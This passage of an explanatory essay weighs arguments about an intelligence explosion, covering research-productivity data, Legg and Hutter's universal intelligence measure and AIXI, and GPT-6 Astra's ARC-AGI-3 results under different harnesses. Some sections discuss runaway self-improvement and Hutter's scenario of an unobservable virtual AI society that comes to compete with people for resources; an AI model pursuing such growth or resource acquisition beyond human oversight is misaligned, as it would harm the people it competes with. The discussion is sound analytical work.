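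These numbers are guesses, and they are subject to the kind of bottleneck Thorstad warned of. If the researchers worked as before, a fifty-fold gain would require everything other than thinking to take up less than 2 percent of their time. Yudkowsky avoids this limit by assuming that they would change their methods and run smaller, quicker experiments. So the disagreement is partly about how far clever people can work around a shortage of something other than thinking, and that part doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined.

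### Is progress linear?

Chollet's step 5 is a claim about history. In his essay, he says physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. In the interview, he cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries over the past century or more. Significance per decade was roughly flat, although the number of scientists had grown exponentially. Such ratings are weak evidence that progress has been linear, because experts can say which of two discoveries matters more but not whether the steps between their ratings are equal.

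The economic evidence is more precise. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define *research productivity* as

*growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers*

They calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so that equipment counts as well as staff. Their best-known case, and the one behind Thorstad's chip figures, is Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is a steady 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by research effort. Because effort rose 18-fold while the rate stayed constant, productivity fell 18-fold, an average of 6.8 percent a year. The fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold depending on whose spending they include.

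They found that research productivity fell by around 5 percent a year in work on crop yields and in medical research on cancer and heart disease. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) repeats their estimate that research effort has to double every 13 years to offset the growing difficulty.

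This looks like strong support for Chollet, but it depends on what one counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues count each proportional improvement as the same amount of new ideas, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand equals going from a million to two million. They call this "just a convenient definition" and say that a more accurate title would ask whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve. If the number of transistors doubled exactly every two years, the same record looks like this:

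| What one counts | Change from 1971 to 2014 | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | About 3 million times as many | Exponential |
| Discoveries, at one per doubling | One more every two years | Linear |
| Discoveries per researcher | Down to an eighteenth | Declining |
| Transistors added per researcher | About 165,000 times as many | Rising steeply |

People can agree on the facts about chips and still prefer different rows. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the working paper, asks why steady percentage growth from a constant number of researchers should be the benchmark. The first row matters to someone who wants to know how much a computer can calculate. Chollet describes science as using exponentially growing resources to produce linear output, which fits the second row.

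Yudkowsky replies that a graph of world GDP refutes the claim of linear progress "on almost any timescale". But GDP also grows because there are more people and more machines. *Total factor productivity*, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, is closer to what Chollet means. Suppose it stands at 100 and rises by 2 a year. When it reaches 200, it will rise by 4 a year if growth is exponential, but still by 2 if growth is additive. In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon found strong evidence for the additive model in American data, and data from other countries also fit it better than the exponential model.

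On this measure, Chollet was right about recent decades, but the longer record gives less support to step 6. In an earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (2022), Philippon found that productivity rose in a fairly straight line within each period, but that the line became steeper in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. A forecaster in 1780 who assumed the existing pace would continue would have missed the industrial revolution. So a straight line over the past ninety years is only weak evidence that AI will not make the line steeper again.

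Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science has not sped up lately, and blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a unified machine. Bureaucracy may be part of the explanation, but he gives no evidence for it. Research productivity has fallen for chips, crops and medicines, in large firms and public institutes, which suggests that the problems have also become harder.

### Intel as a self-improving system

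Ramez Naam made a version of Chollet's argument in 2010, using the example of Intel that Vinding borrowed. Naam holds that people working together with software and vast stores of knowledge already form superhuman intelligences. Intel is one of them, since each generation of its chips can run more detailed simulations and do more of the work of designing the next. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company became larger, and so did Google's. Naam concludes that positive feedback does not have to cause runaway growth, because negative feedback also sets in.

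Bloom and colleagues also calculate that Intel's research productivity fell 347-fold between 1971 and 2014, counting only its own research on semiconductors. This is less disastrous for a self-improving system than it sounds, because the calculation attributes the whole industry's progress to Intel, which paid for just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. Its early productivity therefore looks enormous. Intel was also never a closed loop, since it depended on discoveries and equipment from elsewhere, as Vinding says all such companies do.

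The usual reply to Naam is that people did part of the work in every round, and they did not improve as the chips did. Intel's engineers could not think faster each time their computers got faster, and Intel could not copy its best engineer. Yudkowsky says in his answer to Chollet that each new human has to start from scratch because nobody can copy and paste the knowledge. The novelist William Hertling, who has argued with Naam, adds that people have a handful of children in a lifetime, while an AI could reproduce millions of times in a day.

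If software could do the engineers' work, it would run on the chips it designed, and most of the loop would speed up together. A company that automated the thinking as well and still grew no faster would be better evidence for Chollet than Intel's history is.

### Making the ball rounder

Chollet restated his view in a series of posts in March 2026. He wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than an unbounded quantity like height. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further polishing makes little difference. He thinks clever people are not quite at the optimum. Machines will also have greater speed and better memory, but he says people can mostly get these from external tools.

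Chollet's formal definition of 2019 suggests that the conversion ratio's input is experience and its output is skill, so a more intelligent system learns more from the same experience. There could be a limit to how much any system can learn this way. For example, someone who has watched 100 flips of a coin can't reliably tell whether it lands heads 50 or 52 percent of the time, however intelligent they are, because the flips don't contain enough information.

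This claim differs from the one in his 2017 essay, which counted books and computers as part of intelligence and held that the limit came from the rest of civilisation. In 2026, he treats speed and memory as advantages separate from intelligence, and the limit applies to how well a mind uses what it has. Both claims could be true, but either could also be false while the other is true. A machine with a perfect conversion ratio might still transform the world if it could learn from a thousand times as much data.

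The economist Noah Smith replied in his newsletter, Noahpinion. He takes the idea seriously and had suggested something like it a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao will sound like a fairly smart normal person when the subject is where to get lunch. It may be impossible to choose lunch much better than people already do.

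But Smith thinks that machines could find patterns that even large groups of people cannot. He calls them "cloud laws", regularities too complex for one person to grasp or explain to another. His example is human language. Researchers spent decades looking for its principles with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently, although nobody can say exactly how they do it. People can't find such a pattern just by working together, because each of them would have to notice a piece of it and put that piece into words.

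In Yudkowsky's example of an ordinary biased coin, Laplace's rule already predicts the flips about as well as anyone can. Even knowing the bias in advance would add little after a few hundred flips, so there is almost no room to improve, as with a ball that is already nearly round. For his sequence HTTHTT, the same rule is far from the best, but someone who knew only that rule might put its remaining errors down to chance. Chollet's claim requires most of the world's remaining problems to be like the biased coin, while Smith's requires many of them to contain an order that we haven't noticed.

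Protein folding is a real case of this. Naam once cited it as a problem whose complexity would hold machines back, and Gwern points to AlphaFold 2 in response. The program, also by DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences far better than earlier methods, which supports Smith. But it learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. Without that work it would have had little to learn from, as Chollet would expect.

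### What evidence would tell them apart

The limit on the conversion ratio is the easier claim to test. Smith quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple tools. They think much of the remaining error is due to chance, so nobody can remove it. Researchers could give machines and human teams the same information and compare their forecasts over several years. If newer models stopped improving at about the level of the best teams, that would support Chollet, at least for this kind of problem. If they kept improving well past that level, people cannot have been near the limit.

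It is harder to find out whether thinking or the environment limits progress as a whole. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms now get more patents from the same amount of research, but grow less than before for a given number of patents. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms can patent trivial inventions. If the result holds, though, something after the invention has become the obstacle. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding many researchers, human or artificial, should raise growth, but that they will help much less if the obstacle is elsewhere. So the evidence from Bloom and colleagues, which seemed to favour Chollet's straight line, is also a reason to expect a lot from artificial researchers, if they are cheap enough to add in great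 numbers.

An AI company could test this more directly by giving ten times as many AI researchers the same chips and experiment budget, and measuring how long they took to reach a fixed result. Thinking was the bottleneck if they needed about a tenth of the time, but not if they needed almost as long as before. The company could then keep the number of researchers fixed and give them ten times as many chips. The bottleneck may well differ between fields. A mathematician needs little besides time to think, but faster thinking wouldn't shorten the trial of a drug that takes five years to show its effects in patients.

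## Legg and Hutter's universal measure: can a bounded quantity explode?

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as success across many environments and turns that definition into a formula that gives every possible agent a single number between 0 and 1. Under this definition, the existence of an optimum follows from the mathematics, whereas Chollet's claim that people are already close to an optimum is a conjecture about the world. A number between 0 and 1 can't grow without limit, which seems to rule out an intelligence explosion.

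### The formula

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*, summed over all environments μ

- π (pi) is the *agent*, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action. It can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an *environment*, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, then sees the coins and gets a dollar if it was right. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate.
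- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. It can never exceed 1, so no environment counts for more just because it pays more.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count most.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its rewards.

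There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

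The weights also fall very quickly, so mastering an environment whose shortest program has 100 bits adds less than one part in 10^30 to the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments no more complex than that, although almost all environments are more complex.

A toy example with three environments shows how much the weights matter. One agent is a simple learner, and the other is a program that can only play chess. (The rewards are invented.)

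| Environment | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button you did not press last time | 0.8 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Give up a small reward now for a larger one next | 0.8 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Win at chess | 0 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

With the first weights, the learner scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the chess program scores 0.1. With the second weights, the learner scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 and the chess program scores 0.4. The ranking has reversed even though neither agent has changed.

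Legg and Hutter expect something like the first result. They argue that the chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. But the second weights also fit the formula if one measures program length in a language with chess as a built-in command, which makes the program for chess the shortest of the three.

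### Why there is a maximum

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described a few years earlier. At each step, it does the following:

1. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate.
2. It starts with the weights in the formula and adjusts them according to how well each environment predicts what it has seen so far.
3. It works out the average future reward of every possible course of action across these environments.
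4. It takes the first action of the best course, observes the result and starts again.

No agent can score higher than AIXI, because AIXI maximises the average that the formula measures. But AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn, and hands over the note if the player says yes. After a dozen rounds, yes is obviously the intelligent answer, but the man shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive.

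No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that ordinary programs can score as close to AIXI as one likes. Their version of the measure gives later rewards less weight instead of capping the total. Suppose each reward counts half as much as the one before, and the environment has only two possible responses at each step. An agent that only looked up AIXI's moves in a table of the 1,023 situations that can arise in the first ten steps would score within 0.001 of AIXI, and so would count as almost perfectly intelligent. Nobody has a general method for filling in such a table, and giving later rewards more weight would require a far larger one.

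So any program can be improved on, but the gains must eventually become smaller and smaller.

### Two scales for the same chess player

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) defines an *intelligence explosion* as rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level, and an *intelligence singularity* as infinite intelligence in a finite time. A singularity is impossible on the universal scale because the scale has a maximum, but an explosion is possible if people are far enough below it.

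Hutter first imagines a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe. Anyone can learn a perfect strategy, and more computing power can't improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take far too much computation. Players can therefore keep getting closer to it without reaching it.

Suppose perfect chess play has intelligence I = 1 and a chess program's intelligence equals the time t, so it rises steadily from 0 towards 1 without exploding. We could just as well measure intelligence as 1/(1−I). This keeps all players in the same order, but the program's intelligence now goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

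Hutter doesn't specify what I measures. If it is the share of moves on which the program finds a best move, then 1/(1−I) is the average number of moves per mistake. The last column assumes that mistakes are independent.

| I | 1/(1−I) | Chance of 40 moves without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | About one in a trillion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.5 percent |
| 0.99 | 100 | 67 percent |

Hutter grants that the second scale has a mathematical singularity but doubts that a real intelligence explosion would accompany it. He finds the first scale more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 seems to him only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at t, and perfect play seems 1,000 times as intelligent as play at 0.001, not infinitely more.

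This is an appeal to intuition, like Chalmers's reply about rescaled measures, and the claim about ratios is doubtful for the universal measure. A score near the bottom of that scale doesn't indicate a lack of intelligence. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because an agent that always earns the least possible reward has to understand its environments as well as AIXI does. They also mention that one can choose the weights so that a random agent scores exactly 0.5. AIXI, whose score is below 1, would then be less than twice as intelligent as the random agent.

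Differences have a clearer meaning, because a rise of 0.1 always means 0.1 more expected reward. But equal increases in reward need not be equal increases in intelligence. Someone who needs a chess program that rarely makes mistakes has good reason to use the second scale.

Hutter also gives an argument against his own conclusion. Among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead might decide which of them survives or gains power, much as a split second can decide a race. He calls the analogy weak, but the table supports the argument. Between the last two rows, I rises by only 0.09, while the chance of a faultless game rises from 1.5 to 67 percent. The weights support it too, because if most of what people care about happens in complex environments, a machine could go from beginner to master in all of them while its universal score hardly changed.

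In that case the winner's problem-solving power would explode, although its measured intelligence would not. But a small lead isn't always decisive. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players draw every game, even if one is much better at everything else.

### How much room is there above people?

Nobody knows where people fall on the universal scale. Legg and Hutter suggested that people may score no higher than some machine-learning programs, since much of the brain specialises in handling human senses. Hutter doubts that people are near the top but can't rule it out. He argues that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good reason why the series should end with us.

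In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, treat AIXI as the unreachable end of a continuum. They think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, at least if collectives of AI systems count. They also note that with brute-force approximations of AIXI, computing power must grow very rapidly to produce linear gains in intelligence.

Suppose every additional 0.01 on the scale takes ten times as much computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Universal intelligence would then rise by 0.01 a year, so exponential growth in resources would produce a straight line. Altman's remark about the logarithm of resources also implies a straight line, but this one would have to flatten within a century because the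 score can't exceed 1. Algorithms better than brute force could make the score rise much faster for a while. Genewein and colleagues say that self-improvement might lead to an explosion, fizzle out quickly or do anything in between.

### Speed without intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent and the environment take turns. A machine that needs a century for each move therefore gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second. So a *speed explosion*, a rapid increase in computing power, need not be an intelligence explosion.

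Hutter illustrates this with a society of software minds in a virtual world and asks what they and people outside would notice. Suppose the whole virtual world runs a thousand times faster. A student there completes a three-year degree in about 26 hours of outside time, but to her it still feels like three years. If she can see a clock outside, each minute on it lasts almost 17 hours for her. People outside seem slow to her, but not stupid. To them, her world becomes too fast to follow. They can record it and replay it in slow motion for a while, but the backlog keeps growing. Eventually they may see only noise, because an efficient society compresses the information it stores, and perfectly compressed data look random.

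If only the minds speed up, they have more time to think about each observation but have to wait longer for the next one. An experiment that takes a day feels like almost three years. Outsiders who live at the speed of the experiment see better decisions. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to this improvement, because a mind can do only so much with limited information. (Speeding up only the environment has the opposite effect, with more information for each decision and less time to think about it.)

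If only the number of minds grows, none of them becomes more intelligent. Outsiders would see more inventions per year, but no participant would individually experience an explosion. Hutter allows that the society as a whole might undergo one if it is regarded as a single organism. He is not convinced, because although ant colonies seem more intelligent than ants, it isn't obvious that this continues as groups get larger. Genewein and colleagues are less doubtful, and find it hard to argue that millions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would not amount to superintelligence. They differ from Hutter partly because their definition of superintelligence allows a single system to consist of millions of copies.

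Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. In his scenarios, which he calls caricatures, people outside the virtual world couldn't follow the thoughts of the minds inside it, but they would still notice effects such as new medicines or weapons. Hutter himself expects that if the virtual society kept turning more matter into computers, outsiders would soon be competing with it for resources.

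Speed and intelligence are also hard to separate. Many algorithms find better answers when they have more time, so faster hardware can raise their universal score. AIXI is the extreme case, since it would make the best possible decisions with unlimited computing power.

### The choice of reference machine

The second set of weights in the toy example came from a programming language with chess built in. Formally, the language is called the *reference machine*, and Kolmogorov complexity depends on which one is used. The effect on program length is limited, because a translator lets a program written for one machine run on another and adds a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter therefore considered complexity nearly independent of the machine.

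But program length is an exponent in the formula. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that if complexities measured on two machines differ by at most *c* bits, an environment's share of the total weight can differ between the machines by a factor of up to 4^*c*, which is about a million for ten bits.

This is tolerable for a system that only makes predictions, because it sees what happens next whatever it predicted. Poor starting weights cost it a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent that acts sees only the results of what it does, and Leike and Hutter show how badly this can go:

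1. Pick any behaviour that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing.
2. Take an environment that looks normal as long as the agent does nothing, but pays no reward ever again after any other action.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment about half of the total weight.
4. An AIXI that uses these weights will do nothing, unless it expects almost no reward from that anyway.
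5. It never discovers its mistake, because it never tries anything else.

On a measure with ordinary weights, such an AIXI can score close to the minimum. One can also rig the measure instead of the agent. Suppose 99.9 percent of the weight goes to an environment where the first action determines whether the agent gets full reward forever or none. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, and an AIXI built for a different machine may be in the lower group. Any program, even one that does nothing, gets nearly the highest score under some reference machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already noted that a suitable machine can make an agent's score depend almost wholly on any single environment.

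Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", although Hutter had described it as objective and unbiased three years earlier. The later verdict is correct for the definition as it stands, because that definition does not exclude these machines. But the machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. The proofs do not show that the languages people would choose give very different rankings.

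### Attempts at repair

The obvious remedy is to allow only natural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller (2010) imagined computers that randomly emulate one another and looked for the share of time that each would be active in the long run. Computers that are easy to emulate would get more weight, so nobody would have to choose a standard machine. No stable set of shares exists when all computers are included, but Müller's abstract, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), adds that restricting the set may remove some of the dependence on the choice of machine. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from a standard machine, but someone then has to choose the standard. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), researchers still widely regard this choice as a main challenge for the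 theory of prediction on which AIXI is based.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes a symmetry requirement: roughly, every environment should have the same weight as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. This would deal with some of the worst cases. An agent that does nothing would score exactly in the middle, because it would lose in the mirror image whatever it gained in the original environment. But symmetry doesn't determine how much chess should count compared with pressing buttons.

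One can also repair the agent by making it explore more, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes can help AIXI overcome bad starting weights. Exploration can be dangerous, though, and it reduces only the agent's dependence on the reference machine, not the score's.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness built a practical test that generates environments by running random programs on one simple reference machine. Small changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. This is encouraging, but as they say, it is only one data point.

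Some tests also take account of time and computation. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed a test that adapts to the subject, that the examiner can stop at any time, and that becomes more accurate the longer it runs. According to *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the anYnt project aimed to eventually measure apes, humans and machines with the same test. However, *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concluded from the prototype's results that it did not measure intelligence properly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) counts an agent's use of resources as part of its performance and samples simple environments more often than complex ones.

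Unlike the original measure, these tests can be carried out, but they change what counts as intelligence. When time affects the score, a faster computer can raise it even if the agent would choose the same moves, so a speed explosion may count as growth in intelligence. Somebody still has to choose the environments or the language that generates them.

### What would count as growth

Suppose the learner in the toy example is retrained and now earns 0.8 at chess but only 0.4 at pressing alternate buttons. Its intelligence has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5 with the first weights, but has more than doubled, from 0.3 to 0.65, with the second.

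Leike and Hutter prove that, when all computable environments count, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Such an agent would score higher whatever the weights. But if a new agent does better than an old one somewhere, there is always an environment that rewards the old one forever and punishes the new one once the two behave differently. So no improvement raises the score on every reference machine.

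A claim of growth on the universal scale therefore has to specify a reference machine, and it can then be definitely true or false. But nobody can calculate the exact score of any real system, so there is no record of past growth on this measure from which to forecast an explosion. The only predictions the measure supports are that the score will never be infinite and that no program will be the best possible.

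Genewein and colleagues mention the option of limiting the sum to tasks that people care about. This makes clear improvement possible again, because an agent can get better at every task on a finite list. But AIXI then loses many of its guarantees, and people have to agree on the list.

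## GPT-6 Astra: one AI system judged by rival definitions of human-level intelligence

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can also operate a computer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). "I think we're there," he told reporters, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), though he left others to decide whether Astra qualifies. Information Age reported that several experts disputed the claim. It explains AGI as AI that is as intelligent as humans, which leaves "intelligent" undefined.

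The universal measure can't show whether Astra has human-level intelligence, because nobody can calculate Astra's score. Other definitions are easier to test, and Astra does well by some of them and badly by others.

### Learning efficiency

Chollet proposed a definition in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He complained that AI researchers waver between two ideas of intelligence, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, explain. One is success at particular tasks, and the other is the ability to adapt to new ones. With enough training data or hand-written rules, a developer can buy success at almost any single task, so a program's strength at chess says little about how well it learns. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In outline, his formula is

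*intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]*

- *Priors* are the relevant knowledge that the system has before it starts to learn.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that it receives while learning.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond what the system met in training.

Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game. Both start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge, but one needs 4 units of experience and the other needs 9. The totals are 5 and 10, so Chollet's formula rates the quicker learner as twice as intelligent. Unlike IQ, the formula allows such ratios, but only after someone has chosen the tasks and decided how much each is worth. Chollet also measures the quantities by program length, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

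### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, makes tests based on this idea. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers, or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

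The score works like this:

1. Count the actions that the AI takes to complete each level. Thinking doesn't count as an action.
2. Divide the human baseline by that number and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 gets 100 percent, one that takes 20 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent.
3. Average the levels of each game, giving later levels more weight. A level that the AI completes in fewer actions than the baseline can earn a small bonus, but no game can score above 100 percent.
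4. Average the games.

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5 percent. Because of the squaring, a system that wastes moves can complete many levels and still score very little, so a score of 0.5 percent doesn't mean a model completed only one level in two hundred.

### Who the humans were

ARC Prize says humans can solve all of the games. It paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco, about ten people per game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. So "100 percent" means that some people could finish each game, not that most could. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which testers finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten testers of one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. ARC Prize scores models on private games, which are harder.

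The baseline comes from an even more select group. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on another harness, describes it as the upper-median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level, so players who got stuck don't affect it. A pseudonymous critic, momom2, called this "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its statistics to get the result it wanted, a high score for people and a low one for AI.

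That criticism had some merit when the best models scored below 1 percent, because a typical tester would also have scored well below 100 percent. But the same baseline makes a high score more impressive, since an AI has to match the people who succeeded. ARC Prize relaxed the baseline, which was originally the second-best player, but it reports that this and another scoring change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

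The test may also underestimate people. The testers had about twenty minutes per game and earned five dollars for each game they finished, with nothing extra for using fewer moves. So it often made sense to press a key and see what happened rather than stop to think.

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

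| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9 percent is the best of six results, but the other five are nearly as high. The harness affects the score far more than the amount of reasoning does. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

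OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI knew that the settings mattered, because its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, had reported how retained reasoning and condensed conversations affected Sol's scores.

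### Is memory a tool?

Astra's real score depends on whether the harness counts as part of the system. In its paper, ARC Prize kept harnesses off the official leaderboard because it thought a general system shouldn't need outside help designed for the task. It gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game with a harness from Duke University but scored 0 on another with or without it. Presumably the people who built the harness did part of the thinking for the first game.

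This objection is weak against the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategies for the games. OpenAI says that its settings do not specifically target the test. A person remembers on move 50 why she made move 49, but with the Standard harness, Astra can retrieve its reason only if it wrote it in its notes. If remembering one's own reasoning is part of having a mind, the higher score is the better measure of Astra's individual capability.

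But Astra's memory is not much like a person's. One note that ARC Prize reproduces records the turn number, the player's exact coordinates, and that the player is facing west and carrying nothing. Few people could keep track of all this in their heads for hundreds of moves, and the human testers had no scratch pad. A fairer experiment would let some people take notes and give them unlimited time. They would probably need fewer moves, but ARC Prize hasn't tested this.

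Astra also played in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, so the fair human comparison would be a programmer with a computer.

If any harness counts as part of the system, Astra does not stand out. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, an earlier model from Anthropic, went from 30.2 percent to completing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. ARC Prize, however, believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which provides only a minimal interface, and Astra falls short of that requirement.

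A low score could also come from poor perception. People see a coloured picture, while a model may receive a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs the results. ARC Prize had denied that perception was the obstacle, arguing that the Duke harness let Opus 4.6 solve a game without changing the format. Astra's near-perfect results also suggest that a capable model can overcome any such handicap.

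### What the moves leave out

Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience, but the games are scored only on the number of moves, so Astra's score isn't lowered for anything it learned in training. ARC Prize tries to limit this advantage by making the private games unlike the public ones and by requiring only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide.

Similar precautions did not fully protect ARC Prize's earlier puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours. Google's Gemini 3 used the right colours for the numbers without being told the code. From this, ARC Prize infers that the model's training data included a lot of material about the puzzles.

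Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who pioneered AGI as a field, has a more general objection. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do after reading far less. Astra might score badly on Chollet's formula if the calculation included all its relevant training data, but nobody has measured that.

People were also cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus the bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. If intelligence is what a system achieves per dollar, the testers were far more intelligent at those prices, even allowing for the games they failed to finish.

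ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people learn, and no set of games can show that a system can acquire *any* human skill. Failing to learn simple games was good evidence that earlier models lacked a human ability, but learning them is much weaker evidence that Astra has all the others. The foundation's plan to replace each test that AI systems master therefore need not mean that it is changing its standard for AGI.

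### A profile of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to cover more of these abilities in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of mental tests. The theory classifies cognitive abilities, including the fluid and crystallised abilities discussed earlier. They chose ten areas, each counting for up to 10 percent of the total score.

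| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

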